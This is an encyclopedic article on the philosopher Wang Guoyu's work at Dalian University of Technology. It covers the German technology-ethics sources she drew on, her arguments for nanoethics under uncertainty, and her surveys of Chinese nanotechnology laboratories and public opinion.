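# Wang Guoyu at Dalian University of Technology: nanotechnology ethics and responsible innovation

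## Wang's career at Dalian and her German sources, 2002–2010

Wang Guoyu (王国豫) is a Chinese philosopher who works on the ethics of science and technology. She taught at Dalian University of Technology, an engineering university in north-east China, from 2002 to 2017, and has been a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai since 2016. At Dalian she helped introduce Chinese readers to German writing on the ethics of technology, and she later wrote about nanotechnology, biomedicine and artificial intelligence.

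### Education and posts

Nearly all the dates of Wang's career come from her official faculty page, Fudan University's *Wang Guoyu*. She studied for a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Fudan from 1980 to 1984 and stayed as a teaching assistant until 1989. From 1991 to 1997 she studied at the Freie Universität Berlin for a master's degree in philosophy and in German language and literature. She used her German first, as a lecturer at Dalian University of Foreign Languages from January 1996, where she directed an institute for the literature of the German-speaking countries. In 2000 and again in 2003 she spent a few months in the philosophy department at Magdeburg on grants from the DAAD, Germany's academic exchange service.

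Wang moved across the city to Dalian University of Technology in August 2002, as an associate professor in its School of Humanities. She did her doctorate there between 2005 and 2007, in the philosophy department, through joint training with the University of Stuttgart. She was also a visiting professor at Stuttgart from August 2005 to August 2008. She became a full professor at Dalian in December 2007 and began supervising doctoral students in June 2008.

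Wang's chair at Fudan began in March 2016, but she directed research centres at Dalian until August 2017 and remained a professor there until that December. Work she published during this overlap could belong to either university.

### Technology ethics, assessment and responsible innovation

Technology ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with which technologies people may and should develop and use, and who is responsible for the results. The German term, *Technikethik*, covers more than the professional duties of engineers. Kitano (2009) had to choose a separate Japanese term for it in *Spezifik der Technikethik in Deutschland* because the usual Japanese words translate the American "engineering ethics".

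Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it. The US Congress set up an office for this in 1972, and German institutions later built their own. Responsible innovation means steering research by anticipating its effects, involving the people it affects and changing course in response. The European Union calls its version responsible research and innovation (RRI).

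An assessment of a new pesticide would estimate the residue in rivers and the gain in harvests, and compare the alternatives. An ethicist would ask whether a gain for farmers justifies a risk to people downstream who never agreed to it, and who must answer if the estimate is wrong. Responsible innovation would mean involving those people while the chemists are still choosing a compound, and letting their objections alter the choice. These approaches overlap. Umbrello (2024), in *Technology Ethics*, presents responsible innovation as something that ethically informed design can achieve.

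Responsible innovation is also the youngest of these ideas. Yu Xue, a philosopher at Dalian, reported on an international conference about it in *The Ethical Exploration of Responsible Innovation* (2013). Wang's German sources from the 2000s mostly refer to responsibility and assessment. Chinese authors now often use a broader term, "science and technology ethics" (科技伦理). Wang Shuo of Tsinghua University argues in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* that it has expanded beyond both research ethics and technology ethics, and that its core concepts have become vaguer as it spread.

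### What the German authors argued

Günter Ropohl, an engineer and philosopher, introduced into German debate the view of technology as a sociotechnical system, an arrangement of people and devices. On this view, a machine alone does nothing of moral interest. People design it, firms sell it, and others run it under rules and habits. The whole system acts, so ethics has to examine the system and not only the device or its inventor. The idea appears in the title of an article that Wang published in 2007 with Christoph Hubig, then professor of the philosophy of science and technology at Stuttgart. The article came out in Chinese in *Philosophical Research*, one of China's main philosophy journals. Hubig (2024), in *Veröffentlichungen*, his complete list of publications, gives the title in English as "Technological Ethics in terms of the Frame of System of Socio-Technology". Wang probably met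 Ropohl's systems theory through Hubig, who had edited books with Ropohl and written a handbook entry on the theory.

Hubig (1991), in *Verantwortung für die Technik*, argues that responsibility for technology is a problem of institutions. In his account, a person who uses a tool chooses a neutral means to their own end and weighs the side effects, so the ordinary ethics of individual action is enough. He considers developing and making modern technology different in kind, even where it feels to the engineer like individual action. He had already argued in a 1979 essay that concepts of action made for individuals cannot simply be transferred to institutions.

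Holding a firm or ministry responsible could let each person inside it deny responsibility, but Hubig held individuals responsible too. He wrote on the tension between individual and institutional responsibility in genetic engineering, and from 1998 he chaired the committee on engineers' responsibility at the VDI, the association of German engineers. According to TU Darmstadt's *Wissenschaftlicher Werdegang* (2020), his academic CV, the committee drew up the association's ethical principles, which the European federation of engineering associations adopted in 2007. Kitano dates their publication to 2002. The code addresses individual engineers but has an institution's backing, so an engineer who objects to a project can cite the code as well as their own conscience.

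Hubig also called his ethics of technology a "provisional morality". The phrase goes back to Descartes, who wanted workable rules to live by while he looked for certain ones. Applied to technology, it means admitting that neither the effects nor the values are settled, and preferring choices that let later people decide differently. It also means managing disagreement instead of waiting for consensus, a task Hubig gives to institutions.

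In Hans Lenk and Matthias Maring's *Technikbewertung*, being responsible means having to answer to someone for one's own actions and their results. Lenk and Maring treat technology assessment as the real test of a precautionary ethics of responsibility, and they ask who is responsible when an assessment is made. The question is fair, because an assessment is only a report if it has no accountable author and no decision-maker has to respond to it.

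Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who directs a large institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe and has also written on assessing nanotechnology, went furthest in joining the two fields. His *Handbuch Technikethik* (2013) opens with the claim that rapid technical progress since the Second World War has raised many new questions about how to shape technology and how to deal with it. His approach is procedural and makes ethics part of the assessment rather than a later verdict on it. In his view, most technical decisions follow rules that nobody disputes and don't require philosophy. Ethical reflection becomes necessary when the rules don't cover a case or contradict each other. It then brings out the assumptions and values in dispute, so that the people involved can reach a decision they have reason to accept.

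In Germany, Gräb-Schmidt (2002) rejected this view in *Technikethik und ihre Fundamente*, a book-length criticism of Ropohl and Walther Zimmerli. Gräb-Schmidt insists that every ethics rests on some understanding of what human beings are, and defends that position against discursive and procedural approaches. The objection has force, because a fair procedure still needs a basis for deciding whose interests and which kinds of harm count. A proceduralist can reply that people who will never agree about human nature must still make decisions about things like power stations.

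Wang's fullest treatment of these authors came years later. Wang and colleagues (2018), in *德国技术伦理的理论与作用机制* (listed in English as *The Theory and Mechanism of Technical Ethics in Germany*), sort German technology ethics into three schools:

- the responsibility ethics of Hans Sachsse and Hans Lenk
- the utilitarian ethics of Dieter Birnbacher, with his work on neuroethics and human cloning
- the procedural ethics of Grunwald

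Neither Hubig nor Ropohl has his own section in the book, which is surprising given the 2007 article. Their concerns return in a chapter of about fifty pages on how ethics takes effect in practice, which covers the models and methods of technology assessment, the federal ethics council, the VDI, citizens' forums, the media and the conduct of companies. According to the publisher, Science Press, Germany's strength is that its ethicists used institutions to write their ideas into charters and rules and then to carry them out. Another chapter discusses nanotechnology, bioethics, information, nuclear power and ecology, and most of its sections end with lessons for China.

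### The exchange between Dalian and Germany

From December 2002 Wang was deputy director, and later director, of Dalian's centres for European Union studies and German philosophy of technology. LIT, the German publisher of Li Wenchao and Hans Poser's *The Ethics of Today's Science and Technology* (2008), describes Li, a Leibniz scholar in Potsdam, as the founder of Dalian's research institute for German philosophy of technology. It lists Poser, a retired Berlin professor, as honorary director of Dalian's institute of philosophy.

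Hubig came to Dalian as a guest lecturer in 2004 and has been an honorary professor there ever since, and in 2007 the university named him a "Senior Consultant". Publications soon followed his visits. In 2005 one issue of the journal *World Philosophy* printed his papers on provisional morality and on institutional action in Chinese, and another Chinese journal carried his paper on methods of technology assessment and conflicts of value. Li and Liu Zeyuan, a senior philosopher at Dalian, edited a volume on German philosophy of technology that included a debate among Li, Liu, Poser and Hubig. A second collection appeared in Dalian in 2006, and Hubig's joint article with Wang followed in 2007. In 2009 the Sino-German centre for research promotion in Beijing published a cross-cultural volume on the ethics of science and technology, with a chapter by Hubig on whether sustainability should protect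 what people have inherited or what they may still choose.

Most of this exchange went from German into Chinese. The 2008 volume is the best evidence of a real dialogue, because its editors, Li and Poser, report where the two sides differed. The German term *Wissenschaft* includes the humanities and carries an ideal of disinterested research, whereas Li and Poser found "an immediate connection of science and its practical use" in the Chinese understanding. This difference matters for Wang's project because, if science already means useful science, ethics has to begin before anyone applies it.

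In 2009 the National Social Science Fund of China began supporting a project on the "Theoretical Foundations and Social Mechanisms of German Technology Ethics", which ran until 2012. The 2018 book has almost the same title and probably grew out of the project.

The evidence for these links is uneven. Hubig's CV and publication list confirm his visit, his Dalian titles and the joint article. LIT's notice confirms that Dalian had an institute for German philosophy of technology, presumably the centre listed on Wang's CV. Fudan University is the only source for the joint doctorate, the Stuttgart visiting professorship, the Magdeburg stays, her direction of the two centres and the national project. There is no particular reason to doubt those entries, since Hubig held his Stuttgart chair from 1997 to 2010, which fits the dates, and the two stayed in contact. Wang sits on the advisory board of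 the yearbook of philosophy of technology that Hubig co-edited for years, and Hubig was a fellow at Fudan in 2017.

### Dalian in Chinese philosophy of technology

Chinese philosophy of technology grew out of the "dialectics of nature", the Marxist study of science and its methods. *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China* (Liu, 2026) dates its start as an organised discipline to a 1985 conference in Chengdu. By 2001 its most distinctive group was the "Northeastern school", which linked Dalian with Northeastern University in Shenyang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, and mainly studied technological innovation. Liu calls 2001 to 2015 a period of global dialogue, when about half the books in Northeastern University's doctoral series introduced foreign thought. These books covered John Dewey, Andrew Feenberg, Albert Borgmann and Don Ihde,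 who all worked in North America, and Russian and Soviet philosophy. The series did not cover German technology ethics, so Dalian was filling a gap. Liu names Liu Zeyuan among the school's leaders but does not mention Wang.

Applied ethics had a similar gap. Deng (2005), in *On the Style of German Applied Ethics*, complained that Chinese textbooks defined the subject on the Anglo-American model. On Deng's account, German applied ethics starts where the available principles fail or conflict, rather than applying a finished principle to a case. In a dispute over human cloning, for example, both sides can appeal to human dignity, so the appeal settles nothing and each side has to offer reasons that the other could accept. This account describes Grunwald and Hubig well but does not fit Birnbacher, whose utilitarianism begins from a principle, so "the German style" was less uniform than Deng made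 it sound.

Dalian's philosophers were turning to ethics at the same time. At a national meeting in Zhangjiajie in September 2005, Liu Zeyuan argued that philosophy of technology was undergoing an ethical turn and proposed eight research topics, according to Li Lun's *The Turning Point of Paradigm Regression of the Study of Chinese Technology Ethics*. Some of the German authors' ideas were already present at the meeting. Li Bocong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that the moral subject of engineering is a collective, not an individual, which comes close to Hubig's view of institutions. Li Sanhu, from Guangzhou, argued that decisions about nanotechnology concern every citizen and should face public ethical scrutiny from the start.

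## The argument for an ethics of nanotechnology, 2011–2015

Wang used nanotechnology to try out what she had learned from the German authors. Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and nanoethics is the study of the ethical questions they raise. *Nanoethics* (Wang, Gong and Zhang, 2011) reviewed this young field for *Chinese Science Bulletin*, a general science journal. The National Social Science Fund supported the review with a 2009 grant, probably the one for German technology ethics. The state's programme for basic research, which also paid for laboratory work on nanostructures, helped fund it too.

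Other Chinese philosophers had taken up the subject earlier. Li Sanhu (2006), in an article also called *Nanoethics*, argued that ethicists should move from assessing products and their social consequences to assessing the metaphors and visions around nanotechnology. Li Runhu (2020) named Wang among half a dozen scholars who pressed for nanoethics between 2006 and 2011, but added that Chinese scholars generally still paid too little attention to the technology's risks.

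### Why the field arose

Wang and colleagues find two worries behind nanoethics, one of them about the technology itself. The American futurist Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that machines able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. In 2000 Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would be more dangerous than weapons of mass destruction. The ETC Group, an environmental organisation registered in Canada, called in 2003 for a worldwide halt to nanotechnology research.

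Others feared that such campaigns would succeed. When the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, it budgeted money to study social effects, but researchers used less than half of the $16–28 million available in 2001. Three Canadian researchers who published that figure in 2003 argued that the only way to avoid a moratorium was to close the gap between the science and its ethics immediately.

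If governments pay for ethics so that nanotechnology research can continue, ethicists have a reason not to conclude that some of that research should stop. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this problem, and they assure readers that ethical reflection does not mean opposing nanotechnology.

### Five issues

Wang and colleagues put the safety of materials first. Nanoparticles can enter the body and the environment at any stage from the laboratory to disposal. They consider this a matter for ethics as well as science because, as John Stuart Mill argued, society owes security to everyone equally. They conclude that scientists must promptly report what they learn about toxicity, and that workers have a right to know the risks and to choose whether to take them. The review also relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm justifies protective measures before anyone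 has proved it.

*Global Ethics and Nanotechnology* (Dalton-Brown, 2012) describes a case that fits this principle well. In 2007, seven workers in a poorly ventilated Chinese paint factory developed lung disease after exposure to nanoparticles, and two of them died. It was unclear whether anyone could prove that the particles were the cause. Wang and colleagues leave the case out, although it would have supported their argument better than most of their examples.

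One plausible privacy risk they describe is that employers or insurers could misuse a chip that stores a person's genes and medical history. They also describe a much more remote one, in which engineers scan a brain and have a computer analyse its contents, which would threaten freedom of thought as well as privacy.

In medicine, a device that automatically tests the blood and injects a drug makes it harder to say who is responsible for a wrong dose. Human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's physical or mental abilities, is more contentious because the same device can both heal and enhance. Artificial red blood cells could keep a heart-attack victim breathing for hours, or give a healthy athlete extra oxygen. Wang and colleagues accept that the wish to be stronger and cleverer is part of human freedom, but they fear a new inequality between people who have enhanced themselves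 and those who have not.

Armies hope for uniforms that change colour and stop bullets. The review's main concern here is miniature weapons, which people could trade in secret and terrorists might obtain.

The review uses Grunwald's distinction between fair distribution across generations and fair distribution among people alive now. Nanotechnology may help later generations by saving energy and materials, but it is likely to widen present inequalities because access to it depends on wealth. Many workers would lose their jobs to it and see little of the profit. Rich countries and large companies hold most of the patents, which raises the cost of development for everyone else.

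### The argument from uncertainty

Most of these worries rest on forecasts, and the central argument of the review starts from how weak such forecasts are. Ordinary technical uncertainty concerns how a system will behave when outside conditions change. Wang and colleagues hold that nanotechnology is uncertain in more basic ways:

- **Definition.** A definition by size cuts across physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and it brings no common method with it.
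- **Purposes and results.** Nanotechnology is an enabling technology, which means that it is no end product itself but makes many other products and processes possible. Combining it with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science makes the results harder still to foresee.
- **Social consequences.** Some products are on the market, but most talk of how nanotechnology will change society still rests on imagination.

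This leaves ethicists with a dilemma. If they wait until the technology is mature, the damage may be irreversible. If they judge it while it is still a vision, they have only today's knowledge and norms to go on, and they run a "moral risk", an idea the review takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. An ethicist who condemns an undeveloped treatment may deprive patients of a cure, and one who endorses it lends credibility to a promise that may not be fulfilled.

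Wang and colleagues answer that refusing to judge would evade responsibility, because lives and property are at stake. People need an ethical framework all the more when they do not know the limits of safe action. Ethicists should therefore help shape the technology during its development as well as judge the results afterwards.

The argument is weakest in moving from ignorance to a framework. A framework that goes beyond general caution has to rank some dangers above others, which requires some of the missing knowledge. The review includes a partial answer in Grunwald's point that people can judge some aims and means without predicting their consequences. This works for objecting to secret surveillance of workers, but not for judging toxicity.

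The problem closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. People cannot know a technology's effects early on, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to change. Wang did not use the name in 2011, but *Technology Assessment of Nanotechnology Under Uncertainty* (Gong and Wang, 2015) does. The 2011 version adds a moral concern to Collingridge's concern about the lack of early knowledge, because Wang and colleagues argue that judging a technology early can itself be morally wrong.

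### Assessing a coating in three ways

The review describes three methods for assessing a technology under uncertainty. Sol-gel coatings, a kind of paint, can illustrate how the methods differ. To make one, a manufacturer starts with a liquid full of very fine particles, which link into a gel and then dry to a thin, hard film. Wang and colleagues mention these coatings only under process-tracking assessment, but the other two methods apply to them equally well.

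A prospective assessment infers likely effects from the properties of the material. Toxicologists would ask whether the particles can reach a worker's lungs during spraying, and whether they come loose when somebody sands the surface. The assessment can begin before there is a product to sell, but its conclusions are only as reliable as existing knowledge of similar particles.

A process-tracking assessment compares a real application with the products it would replace. According to the review, researchers at Grunwald's institute in Karlsruhe compared sol-gel coatings with water-based, solvent-based and powder coatings to assess their possible ecological effects. The comparison provides a baseline, since a new coating might carry some risk and still do less damage than the solvents in an old one. But the method needs an actual or at least well-defined product, so it comes late in development.

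A constructive assessment starts from the premise that many people make a technology together. Assessors follow the coating through research, development, production, use and disposal, ask who is responsible at each stage, and set precautions for each. There are more options for prevention during research than later, when the technology has taken shape. By the time a painter uses the coating, the only precaution left is a mask. A chemist can still choose another particle, but knows the least about the effects. Spreading the decisions over time makes this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, easier to manage but does not remove it.

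Wang and colleagues discuss real-time technology assessment under the same heading. The American scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz designed it to run social research alongside laboratory research from the start. It has four parts:

- Analogical case studies draw lessons from earlier innovations. The history of genetically modified food, for instance, may help to predict how the public will receive nanotechnology.
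- Research programme mapping identifies the main trends, the organisations at work, their resources and the relations between them.
- Communication and early warning uses seminars, public hearings and citizens' conferences to find out what people know and think.
- Technology assessment and choice analyses the possible social effects, so that research goals can come closer to what the public expects.

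For the coating, this would mean studying how consumers responded to earlier household chemicals, listing the firms and laboratories involved, talking to painters and householders, and setting research goals based on what they say. According to the review, the scheme focuses less on the hazard itself than on whether the public finds the results acceptable. Public acceptance can be a weak test, since people may accept a coating only because nobody has told them about the dust.

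### Public participation and global governance

The review's case for public participation rests partly on rights. Taxpayers fund most basic research and may therefore ask where it is going. A few people usually profit from a new technology while many more bear its risks, so fairness requires giving those who bear them a say. The case is also practical, because experience in Europe and America suggests that nanotechnology cannot develop steadily without public support. Wang and colleagues took the Chinese protests against genetically modified rice as a sign that people in China also wanted more information and choice. They discuss "upstream engagement", which means involving the public before research has produced products and before opinions have become fixed.

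The review acknowledges that the public knows little about nanotechnology and concludes that scientists must explain its drawbacks as openly as its benefits. It says that scholars in the humanities and social sciences should mediate, and describes them as professionally trained representatives of the public interest. That description goes too far, because although philosophers can help people ask better questions, nobody chose them to represent the public.

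Dalton-Brown found that the Chinese debate centred on scientists' responsibility, while the European debate centred on governments' accountability to the public.

Wang and colleagues also argue that no country can deal with these questions alone. By governance they mean continuing coordination among governments, companies and other organisations, not only formal rule by states. They report that no country yet had a legal framework specifically for nanotechnology, and warn that conflicting national laws would hinder joint research and spread the risks unfairly. They describe a 2007 plan from UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology to set up an expert group first and eventually a permanent international committee for all the converging technologies. Without a common framework, they say, destructive competition would eventually hold the technology back. But they also say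 that every state is pushing nanotechnology for economic and military advantage, and they do not explain why a country in the lead would agree to slow down.

### From possibility to feasibility

According to one passage in the review, all of nanotechnology's possibilities may become real because the technology belongs to the future. Taken literally, this would make self-copying robots as credible a prospect as scratch-resistant paint. Wang began to address this problem the same year in "From possibility to feasibility", and in 2012 she published a paper on feasibility and acceptability.

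Wang probably also wrote an English chapter on the same theme. A blog summary of it, *Chapter 28 On the Feasibility of Nanotechnology* (2024), names no author, but almost all the ideas match Gong and Wang's. The chapter distinguishes potential possibilities from real ones and calls only the real ones feasible. Ordinary feasibility studies, which became prominent with a study of the Tennessee river basin in the 1930s, assess a project's technology, finances, resources and environmental damage. They take its purpose for granted and usually ignore public attitudes and the question of who is responsible. According to the chapter, Chinese philosophy offers a wider idea of feasibility. An action must respect the laws of nature and suit the situation, and those who carry it out must be virtuous, which includes following social norms.

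Four strategies follow from this. The "specific" strategy is to judge each material and use separately, because nano-gold and nano-silver behave differently and a cancer patient may welcome a risky treatment that other people would refuse. The "real-time" strategy is to assess the technology as it develops. The "dynamic" strategy is to keep norms and actions open to correction, to go ahead with uses that have proved safe, and to proceed cautiously with the rest. The "holistic" strategy is to put the interests of humanity above those of one nation and to involve the public.

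The real-time strategy draws openly on Guston and Sarewitz and on work at Karlsruhe, and the advice to keep actions correctable is close to Hubig's provisional morality, so much of this is less distinctively Chinese than it sounds. The clearest addition is the attention to the virtue of the people involved.

In 2014 Wang set out four approaches to nanotechnology ethics in a paper that cites Ferrari's *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics* (2010), which criticises the habit of treating every ethical question, including those about fairness and the public's need for information, as a question about risk. The feasibility papers also discuss purposes, in an attempt to avoid this.

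Gong and Wang take the argument furthest in the abstract of their 2015 paper, where they write that vision, constructive and real-time assessment are limited, partly because they try to predict nanotechnology's future and control its direction. Their own feasibility assessment aims instead at "coexistence with uncertainty", which they think helps with the Collingridge dilemma.

The criticism is unfair to at least one of its targets. Nordmann (2008) explains in *No Future for Nanotechnology?* that Grunwald uses vision assessment to expose people's assumptions about the future, which requires no prediction. Coexistence with uncertainty also doesn't settle the hard decisions, such as when a coating is safe enough to sell. The useful part of the proposal is the advice to keep actions correctable, though Collingridge had recommended much the same in 1980.

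### Does nanoethics raise new questions?

Wang and colleagues partly agree with critics who deny that nanoethics is an independent discipline. Ethicists had already discussed privacy, justice and the relation between people and machines in connection with other technologies, and the review, citing Grunwald, calls the claim to independence somewhat exaggerated. According to Ferrari, Grunwald had rejected all four arguments he examined for an independent field, including the argument that nanoethics must have a subject because it receives so much funding.

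Wang and colleagues reply in the review that nanoethics is new in its object and method. They argue that computer ethics and medical ethics deal with things people already do, whereas nanoethics deals with "a possible and unknown world". They call it a "possible ethics" and conclude that it opens a new area within technology ethics.

Ferrari reports a more modest reply from the American philosopher Fritz Allhoff, who holds that none of the issues is new in any relevant way, but that nanotechnology still deserves attention because it will have many social effects and will raise old problems in new settings. That is enough to justify the work, whatever one calls it. The appeal to possible worlds is riskier because it bases the case for the field on the feature that critics disliked most.

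### The objection to speculation

In *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007), Adam Keiper argued that nanoethics had come too early. Bioethicists began with existing medical practices and technologies, while nanoethicists were discussing machines that might prove impossible. What is imaginable may not be possible, and what is possible may never happen or, if it does, will have unintended effects. Keiper also complained that the proposals ignored politics, and asked how arms control for nanotechnology could come about before the weapons existed.

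Wang and colleagues describe Keiper as neutral on whether nanoethics is a discipline, which understates his criticism. They accept the contrast with bioethics, but they think the lack of an existing practice calls for a new kind of ethics, whereas Keiper saw it as a reason to wait.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt with whom Wang later co-edited a book, made the objection more sharply. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) says that many ethical arguments begin with "if" and a remote technical possibility, continue with "then" and a consequence that demands attention now, and end by treating the possibility as a fact. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first made sure that the trend was real or at least highly plausible. Ethical concern is scarce, he argues, so concern spent on incredible futures is unavailable for present problems. He would ask why anyone should accept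 a particular promise now, rather than what the future will bring.

One of Nordmann's examples comes from James Moor and John Weckert, who first used the term "nanoethics". They had written that nanotechnology could "theoretically" allow someone to tap a person's brain unnoticed, and that detecting a state such as anger might be rather easy. In the 2011 review, Wang and colleagues repeat the point about anger without the word "theoretically", and refer instead to the development of nanotechnology and wireless transmitters. They then ask how much private space would remain if engineers could scan brains. Nordmann's criticism of this slide applies fully to the passage.

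It applies much less to the rest of the review. Nordmann accepts that the toxicity of nanoparticles is a real problem, and he wants ethicists to examine whether scientific promises are honest and whether research money is allocated fairly. Workers' safety and patent ownership were already concerns in 2011.

Wang and colleagues do not cite Nordmann's criticism. Their general answer, that uncertainty makes reflection more necessary, is a good reply to people who would give up the ethics of new technology altogether, but Nordmann only wants ethicists to spend their time on something else. Wang and colleagues come closer to meeting his objection at the end of the review, where they call Drexler's prophecy somewhat alarmist but keep his questions about what is possible, what is achievable and what people want. The last question needs no forecast and resembles the one Nordmann recommends.

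Some philosophers defended speculation outright. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argued that it can reveal values and questions that would otherwise go unnoticed. Ferrari reports Grunwald's argument that visions deserve study because they have real consequences. A vision of cheap cures can attract research money even if the cures never arrive. Grunwald later took the criticism of speculation seriously, writing that if it is true, large parts of nanoethics are misguided.

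*Chapter 28 On the Feasibility of Nanotechnology* recommends practical investigation of particular nanotechnologies rather than abstract speculation about benefits and risks. It also argues that being specific is tactically useful, because general talk about the ethics of nanotechnology may lead scientists to resist, and the whole approach needs their cooperation.

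## Surveys of laboratories and the public, and codes for responsible research, 2011–2016

In September 2011, Wang and two Dalian colleagues began a questionnaire survey of Chinese nanotechnology laboratories. The fieldwork ended in July 2012, and Wang, Zhang Can and Li Xiaoxi (2015) published the results in *Current situation and measures of safety culture in nano-laboratories*. A second survey, in 2013, asked the public in Dalian about nanotechnology. In 2015 Wang also co-edited a book that included several foreign codes of conduct.

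### Safety in the laboratories

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. In the 1980s researchers came to see technical failure as only one of many causes of reactor accidents, and began to study the attitudes and habits of the people who ran the plants. Wang, Zhang and Li divide a laboratory's safety culture into equipment, rules and awareness. A fume hood is equipment, an instruction to work inside it is a rule, and a student who tells a careless neighbour to use the hood shows awareness.

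They chose laboratories because most nanotechnology was still at the research stage, so laboratory staff faced long exposure to the particles. Liu Ying and Chen Chunying (2011), of the National Center for Nanoscience and Technology in Beijing, reported in *Safety and risk assessment of nanomaterials* that no country had an occupational health standard designed for nanomaterials. China's legal limit for titanium dioxide dust was 8 milligrams per cubic metre of workplace air over eight hours. The American institute for occupational safety recommended limits of 1.5 milligrams for fine particles and 0.1 for ultrafine ones, the class that includes nanoparticles, so the Chinese limit was eighty times the American recommendation for ultrafine particles.

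Wang's team adapted foreign questionnaires to Chinese conditions with a sociologist's help, asked nanoscientists to comment, ran a small trial and revised the result. They also tested the questions at a nanotoxicology conference in Dalian. The final version was for workers, engineers, technical experts, researchers and managers in research institutes and university laboratories. The team mostly handed it out on site and interviewed people at the same time. Just under 300 people answered the main questions about their workplaces:

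| | General protection | Protection specific to nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls (296 answers) | Fume hood 85.1%; glove box 41.2%; sealed pipes 12.5% | Laminar-flow clean bench 11.1%; separate work area 10.5%; high-efficiency air purifier 6.4% |
| Safety equipment (295 answers) | Ventilation 87.8%; dust control 16.0% | Particle detector 13.0%; equipment for handling nanoparticles 11.0% |
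| Rules and training (290 answers) | Ordinary safety rules 94.1% | Nano-safety training 30.7%; nano-specific rules 29.0%; early-warning measures 28.3%; exposure manual 8.3% |

The right-hand column makes the laboratories look somewhat worse than they were. A fume hood or a glove box also keeps nanoparticles away from the person using it, and Wang, Zhang and Li recommend both. The lack of detectors is more worrying, because researchers cannot tell whether their precautions work without measuring the particles.

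The deaths at the Chinese paint factory in 2007 had already led to a dispute of this kind. Liu and Chen objected that the doctors who blamed nanoparticles had not measured their concentration in the air or determined their size, and thought other chemicals in the workplace deserved more attention. Most of the laboratories in the survey would have been no better able to settle the question.

People's accounts of their own conduct were more encouraging. In the survey, 75.2% said they would stop a colleague who broke the rules and explain the danger. In answer to a separate question, 31.8% said they often reminded colleagues to follow the safety manual, and 55.7% said they occasionally did. But only 20.6% regularly attended training on nanotechnology. Most respondents also held the government and scientists responsible for preventing risks, and overlooked laboratory managers and bench staff.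 Hubig had described this difficulty in institutions, where a technician can leave safety to the ministry while the ministry leaves it to the laboratory.

The survey is weak evidence about the country as a whole. Wang, Zhang and Li do not report how many laboratories took part, where they were, how the team chose them or how many people declined to answer. The percentages are of people rather than workplaces, so one large, well-equipped institute could raise several of them.

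The figures on risk information also contain a mistake. Of those who answered, 44.1% called the information at their workplace neither timely nor accurate, and 26.3% called it both timely and accurate. The other two groups, 24.6% and 4.7%, are both labelled "not timely, but accurate". One of these labels presumably should read "timely, but inaccurate", but there is no way to tell which. Still, the gap between 94.1% with ordinary rules and 8.3% with an exposure manual is so large that a gap would probably have appeared in a better sample too.

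### Recommendations and the DuPont framework

Wang, Zhang and Li recommend closed systems that limit contact with the material, then glove boxes or fume hoods, with masks and gloves as a last defence. They say laboratories should treat a nanomaterial of unknown toxicity as toxic, use as little of it as possible and prepare for accidental releases. They also want the state to write safety regulations for nanomaterials and learn from foreign ones. To raise awareness, they suggest lectures, display boards and quizzes, and including safety in staff appraisals.

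The quizzes and display boards seem the least useful of these, since most respondents said they already corrected careless colleagues. More display boards will not help much if nobody has written down how to control exposure.

Their model was a framework that the chemical company DuPont and the American group Environmental Defense published in 2007. It has six steps. A laboratory that wanted to put carbon nanotubes into a plastic would:

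1. describe the nanotubes and their intended use
2. profile their properties, their hazards and the likely exposure, from production to disposal or recycling
3. evaluate the nature, size and probability of the risks
4. assess ways to manage them, such as ventilation, protective clothing, warnings or a different process
5. decide whether to continue, record the reasons and share them with the people concerned
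6. review the decision regularly and change it when new evidence appears

According to Semiconductor Digest's *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework*, users make "reasonable worst-case" assumptions where data are missing. This is a workable response to the uncertainty that troubled Wang in 2011, because a chemist who does not know whether a particle is toxic can still decide how to handle it. The framework's last step resembles the "dynamic" strategy in the feasibility chapter, which keeps norms and actions open to correction.

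But the framework is voluntary, and the company that hopes to sell the plastic also judges whether the risk is acceptable. DuPont and Environmental Defense did not intend the framework to replace government regulation or public discussion. Wang, Zhang and Li write that it has changed safety practice in workplaces, but the only application they mention is DuPont's pilot.

### Public opinion in Dalian

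In the second survey, 96.6% of the 741 people questioned supported nanotechnology, according to Zhang, Wang and Lin (2016) in *High support for nanotechnology in China*. Although 88.4% had heard of it, the highest self-reported awareness found in any survey worldwide, they knew little about it. Their main sources of information were news reports and advertisements.

The advertisements may explain part of this. Dalton-Brown notes that Chinese companies used "nano" as a selling point, while Europeans worried about how to label such products. Someone who has seen the word on a washing machine has heard of nanotechnology and probably thinks well of it, without having learned what it is.

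The "deficit model", a common theory in research on public opinion, holds that people reject new technologies because they do not understand them. The Dalian results fit this theory poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that support was more closely associated with people's expectations of the technology, their trust and how they weighed its benefits against its risks than with what they knew. These associations do not show which came first, since people who already like nanotechnology may expect more from it for that reason.

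In *Beyond the Individual in Controversial Science-Based Technology Attitude Formation and Regulation*, Leong, Jarvis and colleagues (2010) argue that people in China viewed nanotechnology more favourably than Europeans and North Americans did partly because the Chinese government tied it closely to national development. They compare this with recycled drinking water in Singapore, where the government avoided words like "sewage" and leading officials drank the water in public. Their argument came before the 2013 survey, but it would account for strong support among people who knew little about nanotechnology.

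Zhang and colleagues warn that support could change, as it had for genetically modified food. Dalton-Brown describes how quickly genetically modified food had become contentious. In a 2010 poll by *China Daily*, more than 85% of respondents worried about its health risks, and 120 academics petitioned the agriculture ministry to withdraw the safety certificates of two strains of rice. A scandal over contaminated baby milk in 2008 had also damaged confidence in food regulation. Events like these can weaken support based on trust, even when they are unrelated to the technology itself. The comparison has limits, though, because people eat rice every day but more often encounter nanotechnology in a coating or a screen.

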